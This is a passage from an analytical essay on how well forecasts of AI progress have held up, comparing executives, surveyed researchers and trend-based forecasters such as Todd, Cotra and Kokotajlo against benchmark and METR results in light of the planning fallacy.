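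Todd's comparison is also limited, because it covers one period of unusually fast progress and many of the results have a common cause. If better reasoning models raise scores in both mathematics and programming, several missed forecasts amount to one surprise. The same forecasters might have looked too optimistic in a period when progress slowed. But the errors are hard to dismiss altogether, because similar ones go back at least to the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022.

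### Insiders too early, outsiders too late

The results appear to match the experiments by Buehler and his colleagues, in which students finished their own work later than they had predicted but earlier than observers had predicted. Company leaders are predicting their own work, and the delay Todd finds, one to three times the promised wait, includes the usual range for the planning fallacy. Correcting for a delay of this size is reasonable when an executive makes a promise about the next product. However, executives also need to raise money, which gives them a motive to choose early dates even when they privately expect later ones.

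The comparison is weaker for the outsiders. The observers in the experiment expected the work to take about a quarter longer than it did, while the surveyed AI researchers expected to wait about 17 times as long for a famous mathematical result as they did. Many of these researchers also build AI systems, though seldom the largest ones, so they aren't pure observers. Most of the AI Digest respondents weren't running AI companies, but the group's benchmark forecasts were neither consistently early nor consistently late.

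The trend forecasters used explains these results better than whether they were insiders. Todd and Cotra both gave weight to the slower progress of earlier years, and their forecasts were too late. Cotra had the history of METR's measurements when she made her January 2026 forecast, so a lack of information can't have been the main problem. Kokotajlo's scenario of imagined steps ran about 1.7 times too fast, while extending the faster trend since 2024 would have predicted METR's later results fairly well. The evidence for adding a delay is therefore strongest for plans and scenarios, while surveys that expected slow progress have so far needed correcting toward earlier dates.
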